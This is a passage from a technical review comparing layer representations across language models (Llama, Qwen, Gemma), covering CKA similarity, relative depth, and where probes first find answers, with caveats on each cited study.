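The first peak is close to the smaller model's by layer number, and the second is close to it by relative depth:

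| Model | Peak for relations or analogies | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, relations | Layers 8–12 | 0.29–0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, analogies | Layers 10–15 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, first peak | Layers 12–16 | 0.15–0.20 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, second peak | Layers 25–33 | 0.31–0.41 |

This could be a coincidence, but it would fit Wolfram and Schein's observation that early layers correspond by number and later ones are stretched. The author instead suggests that the model may process a short phrase first and then the wider context. In a test that put about 100 words of filler after the items, information about the items rose during the dip and was strongest near the second peak.

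The evidence is preliminary. The author repeated the result in Qwen2.5 72B but not in DeepSeek-V2.5, a mixture-of-experts model with 236 billion parameters, and had not released the code. The post attributes the double peak to scale, but it compares models of 28 and 80 layers with none in between, and the larger Llama is instruction-trained.

Independent work gives the post little support. Csordás and colleagues describe one sharp transition in Llama 3.1 70B, near the middle of the model, which is later than both peaks. Wolfram and Schein included Llama 3.3 70B in their study but do not report that layers of smaller models match it in two separate places. Neither study tested relations between items, so neither contradicts the post.

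The double peak is also clearest in what attention and the MLPs add at each layer, not in the residual stream. A dip there means those layers add less information about the relation, but the stream may still hold what earlier layers added. If the stream did have two peaks for factual answers, a small change in threshold could move the onset from the first peak to the second, about 15 percentage points of depth away.

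### Similarity from shared inputs and outputs

Studies disagree about where models from different families are most alike. Wolfram and Schein found about the same similarity at every depth. Usama and Chang tested 16 instruction-trained models from eight families on 800 reasoning problems and found that similarity fell steeply with depth. They split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict better than chance whether the model's answer would be correct. Similarity, measured by CKA, averaged 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it.

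Part of the fall may come from instruction training. Wolfram and Schein found that the late layers of the base and instruction-trained versions of Gemma 2 9B were similar on web text but much less similar on instructions. Instruction-trained models from different companies could diverge for the same reason.

*Latent-MOPD* (2026) compared models with 28 layers each and found that CKA between families dips in the middle layers. Masking a few dimensions with very high activations changed the curves, but the dip remained.

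Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found that similarity between families instead rises with depth. They compared 23 models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, but used directions for words rather than states produced by texts. For each of 1,456 words, they used a Jacobian lens to find the direction at a layer that most raises the word's score. They then used CKA to measure how similarly two models arrange these directions. Average CKA between families rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers.

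Much of that similarity does not depend on what the layers have learned. The unembeddings alone scored 0.64, and models with trained unembeddings but randomly reset layers scored 0.57. Residual connections carry the output layer's arrangement of words backwards through even an untrained stack. This makes 0.57 a better baseline than zero, but CKA scores are not additive, so the difference between 0.57 and 0.78 does not measure learned similarity. Murphy and Brostow compared layers only at equal relative depths, so their result cannot show that equal depths match best.

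Shared inputs have a similar effect. In Usama and Chang's tests, untrained models had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for trained ones. Models were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those that most got right (0.830). Each group had only about 200 problems, few enough for width to inflate the scores. Their paper also lists Qwen2.5 14B as having 40 layers instead of 48, which could have misaligned it with the other models.

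Wolfram and Schein provide a cleaner example, because their measure, neighbour overlap, is low by chance. When they replaced the web texts with random strings of characters, different models still agreed on many neighbours, but the agreement was not specific to layers at matching depths. Early and late layers all grouped the strings by their last few characters. High similarity can therefore come from an obvious feature of the input that many layers preserve.

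### Matching layers, different onsets

Even a real match between two layers does not show whether either one contains a particular answer. Rana found onsets at layers 15 and 26, respectively, for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the pair in Wolfram and Schein's main example. On a proportional scale, Llama's layer 15 corresponds to Gemma's layer 20, six layers before Gemma's onset. The pair of onset layers falls just outside the wide band that Wolfram and Schein count as diagonal.

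The two studies used different texts, which may account for some of this. But whole-layer similarity depends on everything the models represent about a text, including its topic, grammar and format. The identity of one answer, such as the country in the invented example, may contribute very little to it.

Gandikota and colleagues report a similar mismatch within the Llama family, where matching layers between models did not predict where a probe would first find the answer. Larger and smaller models had similar representations at similar relative depths, and blocking attention to the subject did the most damage between 40% and 70% of depth at every size. But probes could find the answer in the first layers of the larger models, and only after the halfway point in the smaller ones. The researchers suspect that the probes were detecting something the models did not yet use, because interventions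 had an effect only seven to nine layers later.
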